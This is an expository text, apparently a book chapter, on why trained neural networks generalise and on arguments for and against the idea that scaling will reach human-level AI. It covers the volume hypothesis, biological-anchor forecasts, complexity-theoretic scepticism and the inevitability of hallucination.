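Networks with random weights compute simple functions more often than complex ones. This would be enough to explain which functions training finds if training were equally likely to reach every weight setting that fits the data. But gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, and it may be more likely to reach some kinds of fitting settings for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias because it comes from the training method rather than a penalty in the loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a common belief that this bias is a key reason why networks generalise.

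### The maximum-margin solution

The best-understood case is a single unit trained on separable data, meaning that some setting of its weights gets every example right. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent then converges to the maximum-margin solution, which is the boundary between yes and no that stays as far as possible from the nearest example. The result holds for the logistic loss, which for each example is

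ln(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the unit's total multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. This loss approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing even after every answer is right. By then, the examples with the smallest m account for almost all of the slope, and training mostly turns the boundary away from them.

Suppose a unit with two weights and no bias parameter is trained on the input (1, 0) with label +1 and the input (0, −1) with label −1. It classifies both correctly when both weights are positive. If we drew the weights from a normal distribution until they fit both examples, the arrow from (0, 0) to (w₁, w₂) would be equally likely to point in any direction between 0° and 90°. Gradient descent instead always turns the arrow towards 45°, where the margin is widest. With starting weights of 5 and 1, which already fit both examples, the arrow points at about 11°.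 It points at about 40° after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, and at 44.95° after 100,000 steps.

Here every fitting direction is equally common, but training still picks one of them. The choice also depends on the loss. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) notes that with a squared loss, gradient descent favours small weights, as in the linear regressions discussed earlier. Researchers dispute how much such preferences matter in deep networks.

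### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) proposed that gradient descent's own biases matter little for generalisation. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. Gradient descent would then find settings that generalise well simply because most settings that fit the data do so.

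To test this, one can replace gradient descent with guess and check, which draws weight settings at random until one fits every training example. If each guess fits with probability p, this takes about 1/p guesses on average. The learner has in effect chosen from a list of about 1/p hypotheses, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, and the finite-class bound applies to that list instead of to everything the network can compute. If p is one in a million, fewer than 1,000 examples guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. (Adding examples lowers p, but never below the volume of the target function, which fits every correctly labelled example.)

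The guarantee is useful only if p isn't too small. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives conditions under which a large ReLU network meets this requirement. Suppose that a small network with w units in each of d layers explains the data, and that the learner guesses weights for a network with W units in each of D layers. The large network can contain the small one, using w units in each layer for the small network's computation. The other units can have almost any incoming weights, as long as their connections to the w units in the next layer have zero weight. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights then need particular values. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, that is about 100,000 of 10 million weights.

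Madhow and Wang's limit on the error is proportional to wdWD/n for n examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result for deep networks in 2024, but only for weights that come from a finite list of values. When weights are continuous, a random weight is never exactly zero, so a working unit can't be completely disconnected from another unit. The small leaks that remain can grow from layer to layer, which adds the factor d. The theorem also extends to wrong labels, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If 1% of the labels are wrong, it gives no useful limit for a network 1,000 units wide, however many examples there are.

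Pakman and colleagues doubt that the volume hypothesis is a basic explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises depends on new data, so the volume of settings that generalise depends on more than the network and its training set. They regard the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which one can define without reference to new data.

### Experiments with up to 32 examples

Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent finds a function with a probability roughly proportional to its volume among the parameter settings that fit the training data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation behind this argument requires infinitely wide networks. Guess and check, which draws random parameter settings until one fits the data, works on networks of ordinary width, but only with very little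 data. A random yes-or-no function fits 32 examples with a probability of one in 4.3 billion, and each further example halves that probability.

Chiang and colleagues therefore used 2 to 32 training images from two classes. Their network, a version of the early convolutional design LeNet, had more than 10,000 parameters. It was large enough to fit all the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the settings found by guess and check did about as well on new images as those found by stochastic gradient descent.

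In that comparison, Chiang and colleagues included only networks with similar training losses after rescaling their weights. They acknowledge that gradient descent does much better without this restriction. Most settings found by guess and check have a higher loss than those found by gradient descent, so matching the losses removes one difference between trained networks and typical networks that fit the data.

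Peleg and Hein found another problem with the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, which drew the starting weights from between −1 and 1, a large range for this network. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network gets every training image right, and training almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. Standard starting weights raised gradient descent's accuracy to 96.3%. They did not change the accuracy of guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this network leaves its answers the same.

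They also started gradient descent from settings found by guess and check, which already fitted every training example. Further training improved accuracy on new images in almost all cases. At least in this small experiment, training moved away from typical fitting settings towards better ones.

Widening the networks improved gradient descent but made little difference to guess and check, and didn't change guess and check's chance of fitting the data. Adding layers made guess and check worse, while gradient descent either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that width helps because of the training and that depth hurts because of the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts when there is more data.

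### A theorem about width and depth

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, 2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simple model of a network in which the learner represents an unknown matrix as a product of other matrices. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as these matrices get wider, but better as the number of matrices grows. They describe the width result as the first standard case where guess and check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

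A rough calculation makes both results plausible. Each entry in the product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many small terms. This makes the entries nearly independent, so the known entries give little information about the others. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest, so its rows are almost multiples of one another. A few known entries then give a lot of information about the others, provided the true matrix has a similarly simple structure.

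The result for depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers. Depth evidently does not always change the volume of good settings in the same way, even in small systems.

### Measuring volume with a random walk

Guess and check is hopeless with hundreds of examples, but physicists have a method for counting very rare states that also works for networks. The Wang–Landau algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings and keeps an estimate, g, of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. At each step it proposes a small change to the weights and accepts it with probability

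min(1, g(current combination) / g(proposed combination))

The walk therefore moves readily towards combinations that seem rare. After each step, the algorithm multiplies g for its current combination by a factor f, which makes a return less likely. When it has visited all combinations about equally often, it replaces f with its square root and continues until f is almost exactly 1. Among the combinations with perfect training accuracy, the one with the largest g then shows how well a typical network that fits the training data does on new data.

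Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the algorithm to networks with three or four hidden layers of 6 or 8 units. The task was to classify points by which arm of a spiral they belonged to, given 40 training points. Networks trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, averaged 71–78% accuracy on new points. Typical parameter settings with the same training loss averaged 83–87%, so in this case training did worse than a random choice among settings with that loss would have.

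Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. Typical settings of the weights usually generalised as well as trained ones, or better. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares such failures of training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes glass, because the loss falls fast and the weights get trapped in a setting that generalises badly.

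### From 30 examples to 600

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. They tested this on networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. They ran the Wang–Landau algorithm with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes, from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The longest run took 645 hours.

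The table gives the accuracy on new images, first for a typical setting of the weights that fits the training data and then for a network trained by gradient descent, with the difference in brackets.

| Images | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 / 58.7 (30.2) | 66.6 / 83.2 (16.6) | 75.0 / 88.5 (13.5) |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 (25.7) | 70.5 / 78.8 (8.3) | 72.9 / 85.5 (12.6) |
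| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 / 59.5 (28.6) | 68.7 / 84.1 (15.4) | 77.1 / 89.0 (11.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 / 58.8 (27.1) | 62.1 / 76.5 (14.4) | 67.3 / 76.4 (9.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 (21.2) | 61.5 / 72.8 (11.3) | 65.6 / 71.0 (5.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 / 61.2 (27.8) | 62.0 / 77.5 (15.5) | 68.1 / 79.6 (11.5) |

In all six rows, gradient descent has a smaller lead with 600 examples than with 30. The accuracies of typical settings also fell within a narrower range as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's preference matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

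Part of the narrowing is unavoidable, because two accuracies that both rise towards 100% must get closer. As the number of examples grew, the ratio of typical settings' errors to gradient descent's errors rose for all three networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. With 30 MNIST examples, for instance, the base network's typical settings made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many.

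The amount of data also can't explain the whole disagreement, because typical settings beat trained ones on the spiral task with only 40 examples. Those networks were extremely narrow, and width may matter more than the amount of data, since both Peleg and Hein's experiments and the matrix theorem favour gradient descent in wide networks. But width doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. In Pakman and colleagues' results, typical settings did slightly better in the wider network than in the base network in five of six comparisons.

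### Rare settings that training finds easily

Even if typical fitting settings generalised perfectly, nobody could train a useful language model by guess and check. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters, from the distribution of its starting weights. They counted a draw as a success if it landed in the region around the trained weights where the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained model's predictions is below 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At that limit, the probabilities of tokens typically change by about 14% of their value. The estimate is about

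1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

or one in a number with 360 million zeros.

The true chance is probably higher. The method moves away from the trained weights in random directions, measures how far it can go before the predictions change too much, and calculates a volume from those distances. Most of the volume lies along a few unusually flat directions that random sampling rarely finds, so the estimate tends to be too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flat directions more often, but they don't know how much error remains. The estimate also leaves out equally good models elsewhere in weight space.

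No plausible correction would make guessing practical, yet gradient descent routinely trains models of this size. It can do this because the slopes of the loss indicate which way to adjust each weight. Similarly, a combination lock with 1,000 dials of ten digits each has 10^1000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 9,000 turns are enough to open it. Parity is the reverse case. There are only about a billion parities of 30 bits, but the slopes give very little information about which one is right.

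In the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, training samples weights exactly in proportion to their starting probability and their fit to the data. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false, but they find a weaker one reasonable, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume. In one test, they trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on certain other images. The region around its final weights was smaller than the region around those of a normally trained network. This result agrees with the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out that training is also biased toward some regions for reasons other than their volume.

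The chance of a lucky guess also depends on where the guesses start. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of trained language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more of these changes improved its results on a given task. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers tried thousands of changes, kept the 50 best versions of the model and combined their answers by vote. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, although some of the gain came from better-formatted answers. The same procedure finds nothing useful around untrained weights, because good settings are too rare there.

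## Arguments that enough parameters will yield human-level AI

People who expect large networks to reach human-level intelligence often cite the universal approximation theorem, the size of the brain, or the steady fall in loss as models grow. Each argument relies on a premise that counting parameters or possible states doesn't support.

### The argument from universal approximation

1. Intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs.
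2. A large enough network can approximate any function.
3. Therefore a large enough network will be intelligent.

The first premise is compatible with a person answering the same question differently on two days, because the function's input can include everything that has happened to the person so far. If chance plays a part, the function can output probabilities instead of a single response.

The second premise leaves out the theorem's conditions of continuity and bounded inputs. The theorem also sets no limit on the number of units, so a "large enough" network could be too large for any computer anyone could build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens are possible, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network could handle them with fewer units than that.

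The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. The premises establish only that some weight setting would make the network behave intelligently. For the network to behave that way, training has to find such a setting with the data and time available. Gradient descent doesn't always do this, for example when the task is to compute the parity of many bits.

The same reasoning would apply to polynomials. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that they can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, yet nobody expects a polynomial with enough terms to become intelligent. People have higher hopes for neural networks because trained networks already write, program and play games well. That is good evidence, but it concerns training and inductive bias, and approximation theorems add nothing to it.

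The theorem does support the weaker claim that, if human behaviour meets the theorem's conditions, limited expressivity is no reason to expect every network to fall short of it.

### Hardware the size of a brain

The theorem doesn't say how large the network must be, but the brain seems to offer a figure:

1. The human brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its neurons.
2. A synapse does roughly the same job as a parameter.
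3. A network as large as the brain will be about as capable.
4. Therefore AI will match people at about 10^14 parameters.

Another version of the argument compares computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which seems to detect edges and motion at a million points ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, assuming one byte per synapse. He predicted that computers this powerful would be cheap enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Grace (2015) reports that by 2009 Moravec thought closing the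 gap would take another 20 to 30 years.

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, which repeats the calculation, calls the step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation". Moravec's figure for the retina is also doubtful. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's signals are roughly 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

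Carlsmith prefers to start from the brain's synapses. If there are 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times per second, there are 10^13 to 10^15 such events per second. He allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not how few a better design would need.

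Computing speed alone has proved insufficient. In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, 400 times Carlsmith's figure, but nobody had software that would make it do what a brain does.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Training can produce software that nobody knows how to write, so a forecast should also consider how much computation training takes. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on several biological quantities, or anchors. The weights in the table and the total for the genome come from an explanation of her report by the research group Epoch AI.

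| Anchor | Quantity taken from biology | Median estimate of training operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | Computing speed of the brain | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |
| Genome | Computing speed of the brain and size of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

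The other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumed that the model would perform about 10^16 operations per second, ten times her estimate for the brain. Judging by existing networks, this implied between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, close to the number of synapses. The training computation is then

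F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations per second of experience and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P. H is the horizon, which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. In the forecast, H ranges from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Two models with the same number of parameters could therefore differ by a factor of a billion in the training they need.

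The genome anchor counts the bytes in the human genome, about 750 million, and uses that as the number of parameters. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, rather than among the brains themselves, and that researchers might do the same. Cotra doubted that they could soon. Such a model would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with about 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. Even if the right design existed, she saw very little evidence that gradient descent could search the space of such models effectively.

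Counting bytes of genome instead of synapses lowers the number of parameters for the same species about 400,000-fold. Cotra also notes that mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same size, so genome size can't explain the difference in their abilities.

### Synapses, parameters and elephants

A synapse and a parameter are not equivalent units. A convolutional network applies the same weights across an entire image, while the visual system needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field, so one parameter can serve the same function as many synapses. But Carlsmith also mentions a detailed neural network model of a single neuron that could imply about 10^21 operations per second for the whole brain. If that much detail matters, modeling one synapse could require many parameters.

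Neuron counts don't rank animals by intelligence either. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region important for coordinating movement, so the elephant has fewer neurons than a human in its cerebral cortex. But another study from the same year estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human. How the neurons are connected and what they learn must also matter.

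Brains may also learn differently from artificial networks, since nobody has established that they do anything equivalent to gradient descent. Cotra points out that babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and objects. A network with 10^14 randomly chosen weights has about as many connections as a brain but starts with none of these expectations.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) objects more generally that the computation needed to build an intelligent system depends on how much its builders know. They could use fewer operations than the brain does if they knew enough, but might need vastly more if they knew too little. Since nobody knows how the requirement changes with knowledge, a graph of computing power can't show when such a system will be built.

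### A rough bound on computing power

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation where Cotra and Carlsmith worked, accepts much of this criticism. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says the method treats computation as the only major obstacle when it probably isn't. He uses it to judge when computation will become plentiful even by cautious estimates, which would leave decades of strong incentives to solve the remaining problems. On that basis he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036.

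This is a better argument than equating synapses with parameters, but it still depends on learnability. The brain is proof that a system with a certain amount of computing power can do what people do, but not that gradient descent will produce such a system. The evolution anchor comes closest to addressing this problem because evolution did produce the brain. However, it counts only the computation in animals' brains and omits the computation needed to simulate their environment.

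Cotra's median date was about 2050. In the 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this now looks about twenty years too late. He says she was fairly close on spending and the price of computing but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected training to become about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency roughly tripled each year. Over six years, that is a roughly 700-fold improvement instead of a fivefold one. Putting the newer figures into a later version of the model moves its forecast to about 2030.

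This error partly supports Yudkowsky, because the computation required depended heavily on what researchers learned. But Alexander notes that the complete change of method Yudkowsky expected had not happened, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends. Alexander found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out.

In *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project credits forecasts based on the brain with a "surprisingly good track record" but bases its own on trends in what AI systems can do, which it considers better evidence. A brain-based forecast can get the date roughly right even if matching the brain's size has little to do with the outcome.

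Human-level ability doesn't require an astronomically large machine, since the brain achieves it with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and about 20 watts. Biological estimates can suggest roughly when computing power will stop being the main obstacle, but they can't identify a number of parameters at which a network will match a person.

### Fewer parameters than synapses

Some people use the same comparison to reach a reassuring conclusion:

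1. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, while the largest models with published sizes have around 10^12 parameters.
2. A system with far fewer adjustable connections must be far less capable.
3. Therefore AI must still be far behind people.

The figures are about right. The largest of the 93 models in the study of obscure facts described earlier had 1.6 trillion parameters, less than 2% of 10^14.

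The second premise fails on tasks that people find very hard. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model with downloadable weights and about 685 billion parameters. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of computation on each problem, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

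In January 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. It solved about 77% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bug reports and feature requests from software projects.

These results show that a system with about 1% as many parameters as the brain has synapses can outperform most people on difficult intellectual work, though not that either model matches people at everything. Anyone who thinks such models are far behind people needs evidence of what the models can't do, because their size isn't enough to show it.

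The number of parameters still limits how much a network can store. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters can hold about 250 to 500 gigabytes of arbitrary information.

### From falling loss to new abilities

1. As developers increase parameters, data and computation, the loss falls along a predictable curve.
2. The curve will continue at larger scales.
3. Lower loss brings greater abilities.
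4. Therefore enough scale will bring human-level ability.

The first premise is based on measurements from a wide range of training runs. The second is an extrapolation, and curves that fit the measured data equally well can diverge widely outside that range, as the earlier discussion of scaling laws showed.

No particular loss value indicates that a language model has reached human-level ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, though the models were far less capable than people in most other respects. A model can therefore achieve a lower loss than people long before it matches them at reasoning or planning.

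A model's abilities also improve less regularly than its loss. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. As accuracy per step improves steadily, the success rate on the whole task barely changes at first and then rises rapidly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some abilities are hard to predict because small models of different sizes all perform about the same.

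Scoring individual steps can remove only some of this irregularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. After suitable transformations, performance closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, sometimes before recovering.

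Some evidence also supports the link between loss and ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even when the models' size, architecture and training settings change. So two models trained on the same text should have similar abilities if they reach the same loss. But this doesn't show what a model will be able to do at a loss nobody has reached yet, and developers often change their data between models.

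Some recent progress has come from sources other than lower loss. Alexander identifies a jump in 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering. The AI Futures Project extrapolates a direct measure of ability, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that AI systems can complete. This avoids converting loss into ability, although the group acknowledges that such trends sometimes stop holding.

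The loss curves do support a more modest forecast. With the same kind of data and training method, a somewhat larger run will probably reach a lower loss, and the model will probably do better on average at tasks that earlier models could partly do.

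## Arguments that AI lacks the capacity for human-level intelligence

Some people use mathematics to argue that AI can't reach human-level intelligence. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted several prominent arguments about language models by the kind of limit they invoke. Some sceptics hold that no computer could produce human-level language, or that none could do it in feasible time. Others hold that language models can't represent the necessary function, or can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of these arguments are about what models can learn, even when they seem to claim something stronger.

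### The AI-by-Learning theorem

If each word in a short, 900-word conversation could be one of only two, there would be 2^900, or about 8 × 10^270, possible conversations, and no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them. This doesn't make conversation unlearnable, because a short rule can cover a vast number of cases. The rule for addition mentioned earlier, for example, covers all of the roughly 10^270 pairs of 135-digit numbers.

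Van Rooij and colleagues go beyond counting and try to prove that no method could learn human-like behaviour in feasible time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation described in n bits and b is something a person might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

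Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin. For example, if 4 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, the program has to be right only slightly more than 0.4% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts. (As n grows, the margin and the method's chance of success may both shrink, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n.)

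To prove that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives random n-bit inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. It follows from a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that no efficient method can always tell which is true, under a standard but unproven assumption of complexity theory. The argument then runs as follows:

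1. Suppose some method solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give the method its inputs as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

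### Arbitrary data and human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic function, so the step works only if the learning method has to succeed on every such source. But a method could fail on cryptographic functions and still learn human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves. On this reading, the theorem shows only that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

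The same proof would apply to the labelled photographs of ImageNet, which networks have learned to classify. It would even apply to deciding whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, which is certainly learnable.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it includes cases that are hard to learn. People can follow instructions for any algorithm, including encryption, which might supply such cases, but Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, learning is impossible, but for an uninteresting reason. A repaired proof would also have to allow for learners whose inductive bias happens to suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that such a learner exists.

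His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. In June of that year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in a psychology journal, without discussing the objection. They wrote that the sun will die out before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. They did soften the preprint's claim that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition reliably, writing in the published version that they "cannot realistically" do so.

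Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an objection from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce a system with human-level language, then either human beings are an almost impossible coincidence or the complexity assumption is false. This objection is weaker against the theorem itself, because the theorem concerns learning from examples of human behaviour and evolution had no such examples.

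Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This is wrong for written language. Twenty tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 are almost certain to be gibberish, while language models routinely continue a text as a person might have. Their success doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers arbitrary data and situations of unlimited size, or show that the models behave like people in other kinds of situation.

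### Bounded computation per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, estimate that a transformer performs about N²d operations for each token it writes, where N is the number of input tokens and d is how many numbers represent each one. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that, for any given time limit, computers need more time to solve some problems. A model that has to answer such a problem in a single pass will therefore get some cases wrong. Sikka and Sikka conclude that language models can neither reliably carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor check the results. They extend this conclusion to agents, systems that let a model take a series of actions, such as running programs or searching the web.

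The principle is correct for a single pass, although the circuit limits discussed earlier are stricter in one respect, because they also restrict the number of consecutive steps. But the principle doesn't apply to every task that sounds demanding. One of the paper's examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ operations with the textbook method. A prompt containing both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴. One pass therefore performs more operations than the multiplication needs, although it may be unable to arrange them correctly. The textbook method isn't the fastest either. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that about n^2.25 operations are enough for very large matrices.

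Writing out intermediate steps adds computation with every pass, and as described earlier, a polynomial number of steps is enough for any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Sikka and Sikka reply that each step is still bounded, but this is true of any computer, since a processor also does a limited amount of work in each cycle. They also argue that models can't write enough tokens for many tasks. This is a real constraint, and errors that build up from step to step make it tighter. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step completes 10,000 steps without a mistake less than 0.01% of the time.

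A model can use external tools for long calculations. For example, it can write a short program to multiply two matrices and have a computer run it. The program is the same length whether the matrices have ten rows or ten thousand, so the model's computation per token no longer limits the size of the calculation.

Checking an answer is sometimes as hard as Sikka and Sikka suggest. In one of their examples, an agent must confirm that a route through many cities is the shortest possible. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general, so people and ordinary programs have the same difficulty. In other tasks, checking is much easier than finding the answer. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can quickly confirm a result that took an enormous search to find.

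### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A language model is usually said to hallucinate when it presents a plausible falsehood as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination more broadly, as any output that differs from the correct one. They prove that for any model, there is a computable function on which it hallucinates.

The proof starts with a list of models h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, which could be one network at successive stages of training, and a list s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on of every possible input. It then defines a function f whose value on each sᵢ differs from the first i models' answers on that input. So f(s₁) differs from h₁(s₁), and f(s₂) differs from both h₁(s₂) and h₂(s₂). A computer can calculate f by running the models. Each model hᵢ is wrong about f on sᵢ and every later input, so it makes infinitely many errors.

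This theorem is correct, but it applies to every computer program. It also applies to people, if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers, so it can't establish that AI is inferior to them. The proof constructs f specifically to make the models on the list fail, and gives no reason to think the questions people ask resemble it.

A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them extremely rarely. If it is wrong on exactly one string of each length, it will fail on a random 1,000-bit input about once in 10^301 attempts. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) proves that enough training data of sufficient quality can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily low. This result is also theoretical and doesn't imply that current models rarely hallucinate.

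A more practical limit concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model trained only to predict text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once. These errors occur because the data contains too little evidence about those people, which a larger network would not fix.

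But a model doesn't have to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid ever stating a falsehood by looking up a fixed set of answers, doing arithmetic with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. This is compatible with the theorem of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli because they count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a different answer is correct.

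Many tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − 9(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

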